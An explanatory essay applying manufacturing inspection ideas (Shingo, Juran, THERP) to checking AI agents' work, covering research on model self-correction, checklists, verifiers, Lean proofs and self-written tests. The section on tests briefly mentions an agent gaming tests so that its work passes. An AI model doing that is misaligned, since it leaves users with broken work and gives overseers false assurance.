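The factory could check for missing springs at several points. An inspector at the end of the line could press the buttons on every finished device and reject the bad ones. Shingo called this judgment inspection and cautioned against relying on it, because it sorts the output without changing how anyone works. In a successive check, the next worker on the line tests the buttons before adding her own part and hands a faulty device straight back. In a self-check, the assembler tests the buttons herself, so she learns of the mistake while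 she still remembers what she did. Shingo classed both as informative inspection, because their main purpose is to give workers information they can use to prevent the next defect.

All of these checks find an error after someone has made it. Source inspection checks beforehand that the conditions for good work are in place. At General Motors, a machine welded nuts to the underside of a metal panel, where the operator could not see them. If the nut feed jammed, the machine ran without a nut, and sometimes nobody noticed until a worker tried to bolt a part to the finished car body. Engineers solved this by running a wire through the electrode that held the nut. Current could flow through the wire only if a nut was there, and without that current the machine would not weld.

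### Devices that make a check objective

A self-check gives the fastest feedback, but a busy worker may forget to do it or be lenient with her own borderline work. Shingo's solution was mistake-proofing (poka-yoke), the use of a simple device that prevents an error or makes it obvious at a glance. In the spring example, the worker counts two springs into a small dish before she starts. If a spring is still in the dish when she finishes, she forgot to install it. The dish makes her self-check as objective as a check by the next worker, and she gets the result sooner, so Shingo preferred the self-check.

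She still has to look at the dish, and people can miss a warning. *What Is Mistake-Proofing?*, a chapter of a US government guide for hospitals, therefore ranks devices that make the wrong action impossible, or stop the process, above devices that only give a warning. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Mistake Proofing Intervention Effectiveness Hierarchy* also puts such devices above checklists, and checklists above double checks. For an agent, a file tool that blocks deletions outside the project folder is safer than an instruction to delete carefully.

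Mistake-proofing is limited because the device's designer has to know the right action in advance. According to the hospital guide, it works better on slips, where someone intends the right action but does something else, than on wrong intentions. The dish reveals a forgotten spring, but it doesn't help if the drawing specifies the wrong spring. An agent that misreads its instructions likewise starts with the wrong intention.

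Grout and Downs also conclude that Shingo's checks are less effective than control charts when defects come from scatter in a measurement. A worker who adjusts a filling machine after every slightly heavy cereal box is tampering with it, no matter how quickly she gets feedback.

### How much successive checks reduce defects

Shingo claimed that successive checks always cut the defect rate to between a fifth and a tenth of its previous level within a month. A large reduction is plausible, but showing that it always happens would take much stronger evidence than success stories from factories that adopted his methods. A factory may introduce the checks after an unusually bad month, when its defect rate would probably have fallen anyway. It may also improve its tools and instructions at the same time.

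Where the factory counts defects also matters. If it counts only those that reach the end of the line, and the next worker catches 80% to 90% of them, the measured rate falls to between a fifth and a tenth of its earlier level even if nobody makes fewer errors. Inspectors catch about 80% of defects on average, so the lower end of Shingo's claim could hold without workers learning to make fewer errors. To show that the checks prevent defects, the factory would also have to count those that the next worker sends back.

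Results from other companies vary widely. Chase and Stewart (1995), in *Mistake-Proofing*, list gains by winners of the Shingo Prize, which goes partly to companies that excel at using his techniques. AT&T Power Systems reduced defects in its outgoing products by 70%, a smaller reduction than Shingo's claim implies. *Mistake-Proofing the Design of Health Care Processes*, the hospital guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reports that the manufacturer TRW went from 288 defective parts per million to two. These figures cover mistake-proofing in general, so they don't test Shingo's claim directly. They are also before-and-after comparisons from companies chosen for their success. They support trying mistake-proofing devices, which are usually cheap (the median cost of the 112 in Shingo's book was about $100 in 1986), but they don't show how large a reduction to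 expect.

### Juran's conditions for self-control

Workers can check their own work only if their employer makes it possible. Juran's conditions for what he called self-control are that people know what they are supposed to do, can see what they are actually doing, and can change the result when it falls short. *About Self Control* summarises the idea and makes the organisation responsible for providing these conditions, starting with clear procedures, a clear standard and adequate training. Workers who meet all three conditions can follow the steps Juran used for quality control in general, which Reshef summarises in *The Juran Trilogy* as measuring performance, comparing it with the goal and acting on the difference.

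The same conditions apply to an agent. Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a web page load quickly and to check that it does. Without a target, such as two seconds on an ordinary phone connection, the agent doesn't know the standard. If it can read the code but can't load the page, it can't see the result. And if the delay comes from a database it isn't allowed to change, it can measure the problem but not fix it. Telling the agent to check more carefully wouldn't help in any of these cases.

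### What companies required of certified operators

*Operator Certification* (Cowap and Schoonmaker, 1996) studied three aerospace companies that trained and authorised production workers to inspect their own parts. One company started doing this in the late 1960s, after a production line had turned out many faulty parts. Its staff found that the features marked as critical on the engineering drawings were not the ones critical in manufacturing, so an operator could have checked every marked feature and still missed the problem. The company's engineers therefore redefined the features on the drawings and redesigned the measuring tools before giving operators responsibility for the check.

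Another company tried operator inspection company-wide in 1976 and failed. When it tried again in 1984, it began with small pilot areas, trained operators to use the measuring equipment, and rewrote each work instruction to specify what to measure and how. An engineer whose instructions repeatedly confused operators could lose the right to issue them without review.

New operators at this company took about five and a half hours of classes, followed by as much on-the-job practice as they needed. An inspector checked all their work for about five working days. Operators who passed were certified, and the inspector then checked a random 20% of their work. After every seven successful audits, the rate dropped again, through ten levels, to 0.5%. The company cancelled end-of-line inspections in an area only after results there supported the operators' own checks.

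Seven successful audits are weak evidence that an operator checks her parts reliably. If one in ten of the parts she passed were faulty, she would still get through seven random audits 48% of the time, even if the inspector caught every fault. But she needed 35 successful audits to reach the sixth level, where the inspector checked only 2% of parts, and she would get through all 35 only 2.5% of the time. Reducing inspection gradually therefore made the scheme much safer than a single test would have been.

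Because supervisors might pressure operators to keep parts moving, the company also gave operators a private "escape" code that looked like a pass on the screen but sent an inspector to check the part.

Between 1986 and 1992, the number of manufacturing-fault cases sent to the company's review board fell by about 66%, and the number of mechanical inspectors fell by 44%. The drop in cases doesn't prove that quality improved by the same amount. The operators had begun to decide which parts to report, so there could have been fewer faults or more unreported ones. The random audits make an increase in unreported faults less likely, but Cowap and Schoonmaker don't give the audit results.

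A developer could copy this scheme by having a person review all of an agent's work at first, and then a shrinking random sample. Each new version of the model should go back to full review, because it is in effect a new operator.

### Where models check their own answers well

The manufacturing evidence suggests that self-checks work best when workers have a clear standard and an easy way to compare their work with it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea by having five language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, revise their answers without outside feedback.

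The easiest answers to check were for satisfiability (SAT), a logic problem. The model receives a list of clauses, such as "x1 is true or x2 is false", and has to choose values for the variables that make every clause true. Finding such values can take a long search, but checking a proposed answer only requires going through the clauses one at a time.

Revision raised every model's accuracy on 234 of these problems. Mistral Large went from 35% to 65%, Claude Haiku from 76% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. Mistral changed the largest share of its answers from right to wrong, at 2.1% of the total. Because it started with only 81 right answers and lost five of them, its corruption rate was about 6%.

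Revision helped less on the other tasks. It raised the five models' average accuracy on each task, but some models gained little or lost accuracy. This table shows Claude Haiku's results on the logic problems and on two sets of multiple-choice questions, with Stav and colleagues' percentages converted into counts. As before, revision harms a model that starts above the break-even accuracy.

| | Logic problems | Hard reasoning questions | Expert-level exam questions |
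|---|---|---|---|
| Right before revision | 177 of 234 (75.6%) | 140 of 400 (35.0%) | 22 of 200 (11.0%) |
| Wrong answers corrected | 42 of 57 (74%) | 51 of 260 (20%) | 22 of 178 (12%) |
| Right answers spoiled | 0 of 177 (0%) | 53 of 140 (38%) | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Break-even accuracy | 100% | 34% | 14% |
| Right after revision | 219 (93.6%) | 138 (34.5%) | 27 (13.5%) |

On the exam questions, Claude Haiku changed 17 of its 22 right answers to wrong ones, but its score still rose slightly because it had so many wrong answers to correct. Many of the right answers were probably lucky guesses, so revising them was close to guessing again. On the reasoning questions, the model started just above its break-even accuracy, the level at which revision corrects as many answers as it ruins, and its score fell slightly.

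The break-even condition explains how these gains can fit with the losses in earlier studies. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 started with 95.5% of its mathematics answers right, so revision could help only if its correction rate was more than 21 times its corruption rate. That is hard to achieve when checking an answer means solving the problem again. Gemini 3 Pro started with even higher accuracy on the logic problems, but it corrected all seven of its wrong answers and spoiled none of its right ones. Revision can therefore help even when starting accuracy is high, if the model can reliably recognise a right answer.

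Corruption rates also differ between models on the same task. The larger Llama model lost accuracy on Zhang's reading questions, while the open model Olmo-3.1-32B gained 1.7 percentage points. Olmo corrected a smaller share of its wrong answers than Llama did, but spoiled only 1.4% of its right ones.

Stav and colleagues also looked for a link between gains and ease of checking within one collection of 23 kinds of reasoning task. Two language models rated how easy each kind was to verify. The ratings were a useful guide to the average gain from revision, with a correlation of 0.65, but they didn't determine it. Scores fell 4.3 points on film recommendations, which were hard to verify, though the largest gain, 16.2 points, was on logic-grid puzzles, which had a below-average rating. The task with the highest rating gained only 3.1 points.

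When a task has no clear standard, self-checking can lead to pointless changes. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue for several words, Claude Haiku replaced its first clue 98.7% of the time, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved at least slightly, so useful revision is possible in this game.

The gains on the logic problems may overstate the value of a second pass. Only the revision prompt told the models to check each clause one by one, and Stav and colleagues didn't test whether adding that instruction to the first prompt would have produced the same gains. They also didn't compare revision with a vote among several answers. A short program could check answers to these logic problems without error, so the result matters most for tasks with equally clear criteria that only a reader can apply.

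### Giving the model the criteria

Most requests don't come with a list of clauses, but someone can write one. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 problems in subjects including law, mathematics and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten yes/no questions. An answer passed only if it satisfied every item. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 29.5% of the problems at first and 31.3% after revising four times without help. When given the checklist before revising, it passed 75.8%.

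This is strong evidence that the model could do much more when told what to fix. But Lee and colleagues wrote most of the checklists using reference answers, so some items probably revealed part of the answer. A user who writes criteria without knowing the answer would probably gain less. When models received feedback on only half of the items, they corrected those but still had difficulty with the rest, so a model may overlook a requirement that isn't on the list.

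In *RubricRefine*, LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026) had models write criteria without a reference answer. The task was to write a program that calls several tools in sequence, for example to plan a trip. The model first turned the request and the tools' documentation into a list of specific checks, such as whether the program used the right tool, whether each call matched the documentation, and whether each value came from the request or an earlier result. Before running the program, the model checked and revised it against this list, which stayed fixed.

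One program passed "-pool" to a hotel-booking tool to request a hotel without a pool. The tool had no such option, but the program would have run without an error message. The check caught the mistake, and the model rewrote the program to remove hotels with pools from the results.

The table shows the average success of seven models with each method.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 62% |
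| Free-form self-criticism | 64% |
| Run the program and revise | 74% |
| Revise with a general checklist | 78% |
| Revise with a checklist for the task | 86% |

Running the program helped less than the checklists did. According to LeVine and colleagues, this was because it prompted a revision only when the program crashed. The checklist for the task also helped when agents worked over several turns and checked each piece of code before running it, but it made no difference on tasks that mostly needed a single tool call.

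The method fails when the documentation is wrong. LeVine and colleagues replaced the name of every input in the tools' documentation with a meaningless one. GPT-4o then succeeded 60% of the time without the checklist and only 42% with it, because it rewrote correct calls to match the false names. The aerospace company with the wrong features on its drawings had a similar problem. When LeVine and colleagues shortened the documentation instead, success fell overall, but the checklist still raised it by about 20 points.

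### Replacing "check your work"

Suppose a charity asks an agent to summarize the March expenses of its offices in Lyon, Porto and London on one page, by category and in euros, and to check its work. Each office supplies a file of numbered payments. The agent merges the files, adds up each category and confirms that the categories sum to the total at the bottom of the page.

The summary could pass this check and still be wrong. Suppose Lyon spent €41,200, Porto €18,300 and London £22,000. If the agent treats the pounds as euros, the categories add up to its total of €81,500, but at €1.15 to the pound the right total is €84,800.

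The charity could replace "check your work" with criteria that it agrees with the agent before the agent starts:

1. Every payment in the three files counts exactly once.
2. The summary converts pounds at the rate on the finance office's March rate sheet.
3. Refunds reduce the total of their category.
4. The categories add up to the converted total of the three original files.
5. The saved document fits on one page.

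*Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a paper on training models with checklists, recommends that each item test one thing, be necessary, and be verifiable directly from the request and the answer. "Is the summary clear?" doesn't meet the last requirement. When experts wrote the marking criteria for *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, they replaced such items with properties that someone could observe in the finished file. The one-page limit is such a property. The agent can draft the checklist, but the charity has to read it, because the agent may not know that the finance office has a rate sheet.

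The agent first checks its plan, which is to merge the files, group the payments and add them up. It compares the plan with the criteria and finds that there is no step for converting pounds and that nobody has supplied the rate sheet. It asks for the sheet before doing any work. This is source inspection, and a mistake takes the least work to fix at this point.

The agent checks again after merging the files. They contain 120, 80 and 95 payments, so the merged table should have 295 rows, but it has only 262. The agent looks for the missing 33 and finds that it read London's dates in the American order. A payment on 4 March became one on 3 April, and the agent left it out as belonging to the wrong month. The row count works like the dish of springs, because the agent doesn't have to judge its own work. If one payment were missing and another duplicated, the count would still be correct, so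 the agent should compare the payment numbers as well.

The agent doesn't need to apply all five criteria after every step. A check is most useful where later steps depend on the result, or before an action that the agent can't undo, such as emailing the summary to the trustees.

At the end, the agent opens the saved document instead of relying on its record of what it wrote. It compares the total with €84,800, the result of a separate calculation using the original files, and confirms that the refunds and the page length are right.

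All of these checks would still pass if the second criterion were wrong. The charity's auditors might require the exchange rate on the day of each payment, in which case the agent would have verified the wrong total. Someone who knows the accounts should therefore read the five lines of criteria before the agent starts, which takes much less time than checking 295 payments.

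## Checking with tests, tools and proofs

The charity's agent would probably not have noticed the 33 missing payments by rereading the merged table, because every row in it looked normal. The count from the original files helped because it gave the agent information that was not in its own work.

Other outside feedback works the same way. A model can write a program without being able to work out what it returns for a long input, but running the program shows the output. A user can point out that she wanted something else. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) measured how much such comments help in 1,000 naturalistic cases. When a large model revised its response, it resolved the user's issue 70% of the time without seeing the feedback and 89% of the time with it. For a small model, the rates were 26% and 53%.

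### Asking again under a sound verifier

Some outside checks are also sound verifiers, which means they never accept an answer that is wrong under the stated criterion. They may still reject some right answers.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared such verifiers with GPT-4's own checks on four kinds of problem, using 100 of each. The Game of 24 involves combining four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Graph colouring involves colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Blocksworld involves finding a sequence of moves that rearranges blocks, and a disguised version replaces its vocabulary with unrelated words such as "succumb". A short program can check an answer to any of these by evaluating the expression, comparing the colours of connected points, or carrying out the plan.

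GPT-4 could revise each answer up to 15 times, and was given all its earlier attempts and the criticism of them. In one version GPT-4 checked the answers, and in others a sound verifier did. The researchers also tried repeating the original question, without the criticism or history, until the verifier accepted an answer or 15 attempts had failed.

| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Disguised Blocksworld |
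|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Vote among 15 answers | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |
| Revise, GPT-4 checks | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Revise, verifier only reports "wrong" | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Revise, verifier reports the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Ask again, verifier checks | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |

GPT-4's own checking lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks, including graph colouring. In a separate test, GPT-4 rejected 357 of 382 wrong colourings but also 113 of 118 correct ones. It judged 72% of the colourings correctly, yet its kappa was slightly below zero, so its verdicts were no better than chance. The loop therefore discarded nearly every correct colouring and kept revising. In Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected only 15% of the correct plans, its checking helped.

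Simply asking the model again kept most of the gain from the verifier. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the criticism matters little, but this is too strong for Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%. With 100 problems, that difference is far too large to be chance.

Repeated attempts work only if the checker seldom accepts a wrong answer. Suppose GPT-4 produces 1,000 answers to the Game of 24, of which 50 are right, and checks them itself. In the separate test it accepted 79% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so here it would accept about 40 right answers and 99 wrong ones. A sound verifier that rejected half of the right answers would still be useful, because the model could make more attempts. It also lets the user know when the model has failed. If it rejects all 15 colourings, she knows the model has not found a solution, whereas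 a vote would have given her a wrong one.

A sound verifier can't supply an answer that the model never produces. If GPT-4 had the same 16% chance of finding a correct colouring for every problem on each attempt, it would solve 93% of them in 15 attempts. It solved 40% in 15 attempts and 44% in 25, probably because many of the problems were too hard for it.

Newer models can check some kinds of answer well, as they did on Stav and colleagues' logic problems. But they still benefit from a sound verifier, because it never accepts a wrong answer.

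### Two reviews of the evidence

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no reliable evidence that models could correct their answers in general tasks when prompted to criticise them. The exceptions were a few favourable tasks, such as those where an answer divides into parts that the model can check one at a time. Correction also worked with reliable outside feedback, and after large-scale training in self-correction. The survey's evidence included Huang and colleagues' negative results. Given the later gains by o3-mini and a few other models, the survey's first conclusion is best read as describing the models available at the time.

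If a model can use a search tool only when revising, revision can look more effective than it is, as Kamoi and colleagues point out. The clearer instructions in Self-Refine's feedback prompt had the same effect. A developer should therefore let the model search when writing its first answer too. Running code is different because a program has to exist before anyone can run it.

In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares correction methods on seven sets of questions. The clearest evidence for outside feedback is their comparison of one method, Reflexion, with and without tools. On one set of competition mathematics problems, models averaged 75.1% without correction, 65.0% with Reflexion but no tools, and 81.4% with Reflexion and tools. On questions that require facts from several documents, the figures were 80.8%, 69.5% and 88.0%.

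However, Self-Refine scored 81.8% on the same mathematics problems without using tools, so gains don't always require a tool. Self-Refine also raised the average score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The lower baseline suggests that something was wrong with the first answers, perhaps their format, and that revision partly fixed it.

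Tie and colleagues' results only partly support two of their other conclusions. The first is that reasoning models gain little from further correction. DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model, did gain little, but QwQ improved on most of the sets. The second is that a plain instruction to reason step by step is competitive with the more elaborate methods, but on average it beat the baseline on only two of the seven sets.

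### Proofs that a computer checks

The verifiers for these puzzles each work on one kind of problem, but a proof checker can check a proof of any statement written in its language. In the language Lean, a user writes a theorem and its proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel rejects the proof if any step fails. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proofs an ideal task for language models, because invented nonsense does no harm when the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

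The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is the most striking example. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had made with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read critically. The next day Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

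That certification rests on four checks. Experts had examined the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of Alpöge's library with Mathlib's statement and found them identical. This comparison mattered because a library that large could contain an unfamiliar definition of a familiar symbol in the final theorem. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

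Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published a log of such checks on the day of the release. The log covers all 175,187 files and shows that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean lets an author declare any statement an axiom, so a proof with an extra axiom could assume what it was meant to prove. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks using Claude Code, but the verdicts came from the proof checkers, which anyone can rerun.

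Proofs can also show that software is free of certain faults. Testers often use fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can never cover every input, because there are about 10²⁴ possible inputs of ten bytes alone, and a computer that tried a million per second would need nearly 40 billion years to try them all.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The project turned existing fuzzing tests into formal statements, according to the Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026). Claude then proved that the tested programs would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes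 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including one in a widely used library for reading XML files that let certain inputs overwrite memory.

### What a proof leaves unchecked

A proof shows that a formal statement is true, but not that it matches what its author meant. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list and asks for a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. She also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input, but a proof checker would not detect that omission.

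For the Riemann hypothesis the risk was small. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote the criterion for their own work. The release also proves a more general result about related functions, and the formal statement of that result was new. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty or so lines that a person has to read and tests what would happen if each condition were missing. For example, the general statement would be false without one strict inequality, because some of these functions have zeros that the inequality excludes.

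People would soon have noticed a mistake of that kind, since nobody could have proved the false statement. An error that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If a condition had excluded too many zeros, the proof might have succeeded but shown less than mathematicians wanted.

The proofs for the 123 libraries concern only crashes, so a library could read every file incorrectly and still pass. They cover only the parts of each library that the test program uses, when compiled for one family of chips. Proofs can establish more where a precise description of the correct behaviour exists. OpenNET reports that, in the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard.

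*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) adds that a proof may be about a simplified model of a program instead of the program itself. An agent might translate a program into Lean and prove the translation correct, but if the translation contains an error, the real program may still be faulty. Anthropic reduced this risk by working on the compiled code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but they are right that as proofs get easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in deciding what to prove. The charity had the same difficulty with its exchange rate.

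### Tests that contain the program's mistake

Most software comes with no formal statement to prove, so agents rely on tests, which they often write themselves. Suppose a coupon is valid for orders of at least €25, and the agent reads this as "more than €25". It will write a test in which an order of exactly €25 doesn't qualify. A correct program will fail this test, while one with the same error will pass. This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to game the test.

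In *ExeCRE*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the damage on 182 programming-contest problems. The methods they tested included ConTested, in which a model writes tests and then repeatedly revises both the tests and the program, and TextGrad, in which the model criticises the program. Their own method, ExeCRE, tries to find out whether the source of the tests is reliable before using them. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model trained before the problems came out.

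| Method | Correct programs that got criticism | Problems solved at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | – | 27.4% |
| ConTested | 48.4 | 16.2% |
| TextGrad | 50.4 | 31.5% |
| ExeCRE | 7.4 | 32.5% |

The model started with about 50 correct programs. ConTested wrongly flagged nearly all of them as faulty, and only about 29 problems had a correct program at the end. ConTested was designed to have a stronger model or a person help with the tests, so the comparison is a little unfair, but it is still a fair test of what happens when one model does everything.

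TextGrad criticised just as many correct programs and still raised the score. This may be because the model can respond to a vague criticism with a harmless edit, but can satisfy a test with a wrong expected value only by breaking the program. So the number of false alarms doesn't measure how much harm they do.

ExeCRE first has the model write ten simple, slow programs for the same problem, because models make fewer mistakes when speed doesn't matter. It runs all ten on about 300 random inputs and estimates each program's reliability from the pattern of agreement. A majority vote on each input can pick the wrong answer. In Dong and colleagues' example, three programs implement the coupon rule correctly, two wrongly require more than €25, and two wrongly require more than three items. For an order of exactly €25 with exactly three items, the four faulty programs outvote the three correct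 ones. Over many inputs, however, the two kinds of faulty program fail in different cases, and a statistical model can use this to identify the reliable programs.

If the best program's estimated reliability is at least 95%, the loop uses its outputs as the expected values in the tests. Otherwise, the loop uses only the example tests that came with the problem. With GPT-5.2, correct programs drew criticism on 14 problems, compared with 113 under TextGrad. The final score was 72.8%, compared with 69.9% for TextGrad and 62.7% without revision. GPT-5.2 may have seen these problems in training, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the scores.

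With DeepSeek-V3.2, about 13% of the programs the method adopted as references were incorrect. Dong and colleagues found that wrong adoptions were no more common when all the faulty programs made the same mistake, but they checked this only on problems where at least one of the ten programs was correct. If the model misreads the problem in the same way all ten times, the programs will agree and ExeCRE will adopt a wrong one. Expected values from the person who set the task don't depend on the model's reading of it, so a few examples from her may be more useful than hundreds of generated tests.

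### Test results from an earlier version

A test result describes the version of the program that was tested. If the agent then edits the program, the result may no longer apply, but it remains in the conversation unchanged.

In an example from *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026), a program should encode text by moving each letter four places along the alphabet. The original program moved letters 12 places, and the model corrected this to four. When the researchers then gave the model the old program's failure report as if it described the new one, the model changed the four back to 12 in all five runs.

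To measure how common this is, they took 27 programming tasks, each with one correct program, and asked two small Qwen models to revise those programs under different conditions. The models were allowed to leave the code unchanged. Each condition had five runs per task, for a total of 135 attempts.

| Information given with the correct program | Broken by the 7B model | Broken by the 14B model |
|---|---|---|
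| No test result | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text of the same length as a report | 2 | 17 |
| Up-to-date test report | 5 | 4 |
| Failure report from an earlier, faulty version | 12 | 34 |

The larger model broke 34 programs after an out-of-date report and four after a current one. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 9 to 37, so the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The model also broke 17 programs after neutral text, so some of the harm came from the long prompt and the invitation to revise. The out-of-date report roughly doubled the number of broken programs compared with neutral text.

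Even with current test reports, a model that keeps revising can break a correct program. In a related experiment, Gao and colleagues forced the smaller model to revise three times. With current reports, 82% of its programs were correct after one revision and 67% after two. The share of runs in which it had written a correct program at some point kept rising, to 85%. By the third revision, the model had written a correct program and then replaced it with an incorrect one in 16% of runs.

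The remedy is to label each test result with an identifier for the exact code it describes, discard the result when the code changes, and run the tests again. The program around the agent should also save the last version that passed. Gao and colleagues tried a set of such safeguards, including a rule that an edit took effect only if the new version passed further tests. Starting from correct programs, the smaller model broke 13 of 135 without the safeguards and none with them. Starting from faulty programs, it repaired 93 with the safeguards and 100 without. The study doesn't separate the safeguards' effects, so it is unclear which one led to the seven fewer repairs. These models are much weaker than current ones, which may be better at noticing that a report doesn't match the code, but rerunning the tests usually takes so little time and computation that nobody needs to rely on that.

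### Correct feedback that the model fails to use

Feedback can also be correct and up to date without leading to a correction. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this under nearly ideal conditions. Whenever a model gave a wrong answer, a second model, given the right answer and often a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The first model could then try again, up to ten times.

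The explanations helped a great deal. Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on a set of hard competition mathematics problems, 26.7 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But every model scored lower than it would have if it had used all the good feedback, and even the best models fell 15 to 25 points short on the same problems.

The researchers then had another model, o4-mini, classify the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds on four sets of questions. Depending on the set and version, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of the errors to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of its classifications in a sample.

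Jiang and colleagues call this resistance to feedback, a term that covers two different problems. A model may fail to act on the feedback, or may act on it and still lack the ability to solve the problem. The results contain signs of both. On multiple-choice questions, models often repeated one or two options that had already been rejected, when they could have found the answer by trying the rest. On an unfamiliar form of multiplication, no model scored above 20%, which looks more like a lack of ability. A program can reduce the repetition by drawing many answers and removing those that the checker has already rejected. In their experiments, this raised scores but did not close the gap.

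In *Feedback Friction* a language model wrote the feedback, so some of it was bad. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, removed this problem by using tasks that a program can check perfectly. The three kinds of task were writing a text of an exact length that contains certain phrases, putting given words in given positions, and writing a set number of sentences without forbidden words. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, including how many words to add or remove. Nineteen models each attempted 480 tasks of each kind, with up to eight revisions per task.

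Average success ranged from 17.4% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 99.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%. The best recent models therefore rarely fail this way, at least on tasks like these, but many cheaper models still often do, and size is a poor predictor of which ones. Llama 3.1 8B hit the exact length 79% of the time, while Qwen3 32B, which is four times as large, did so 30% of the time. Llama also did much better than other small models when they revised the same drafts, so its lead isn't explained by better first drafts. One Qwen model typically left the word count unchanged when the program's feedback was to cut up to ten words or add up to 20.

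These models met two of Juran's conditions for self-control because they had the standard and an exact measure of how far they were from it. Some didn't meet the third, which is being able to change the result reliably. More detailed feedback won't help such a model, so a developer would do better to use a different one.

Between 79% and 90% of the failed runs, depending on the kind of task, included a draft identical to an earlier one. When a draft repeated, the researchers tried deleting the earlier conversation, leaving only the task, the latest draft and its list of violations. On the exact-length tasks, this made the next draft more likely to be new, by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B, another small model. Their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points. On other tasks and models, deleting the history sometimes made repetition worse.

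Repetition is still a useful warning. Among the exact-length runs that had not succeeded after four revisions, those with more repeated drafts were much less likely to succeed in the next four, even after the researchers adjusted for how far each draft was from the target. A program can detect an identical draft with very little computation, and could then stop the loop and pass the task to a stronger model or a person instead of running the remaining rounds.

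## Choosing who does the check

Handing a stuck task to a stronger model or a person helps only if the new checker catches what the old one missed. Even a very good checker may miss an error if it tends to make the same mistakes as the maker. Nuclear engineers have had to quantify this problem because ignoring it makes a plant look much safer than it is.

Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, give the example of an operator who has to reopen two valves after maintenance. The system works if either valve is open. The operator forgets a valve of this kind 1% of the time, so if the two lapses were unrelated, he would forget both once in 10,000 times. But because the valves are next to each other, he is certain to forget the second if he forgets the first, and he leaves both closed once in 100 times.

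### Five levels of dependence

The handbook describes THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and a colleague developed at Sandia in the early 1960s. THERP divides dependence between actions into five levels. Each level has an equation for the chance that a second action, such as a check on the first, fails when the first has failed.

Let k be the chance that the checker misses an error when the maker's mistake doesn't influence her. Suppose the maker gets 10% of jobs wrong and k is also 10%.

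| Dependence | Chance of a miss, given an error | With k = 10% | Faulty jobs that escape, out of all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

All five equations have the same form:

chance of a miss = a + (1 − a)k

The degree of dependence, a, is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. One way to read the formula is that the checker is certain to repeat a fraction a of the maker's errors and judges the rest independently. At high dependence (a = 1/2), she repeats half of the errors, however carefully she checks the others.

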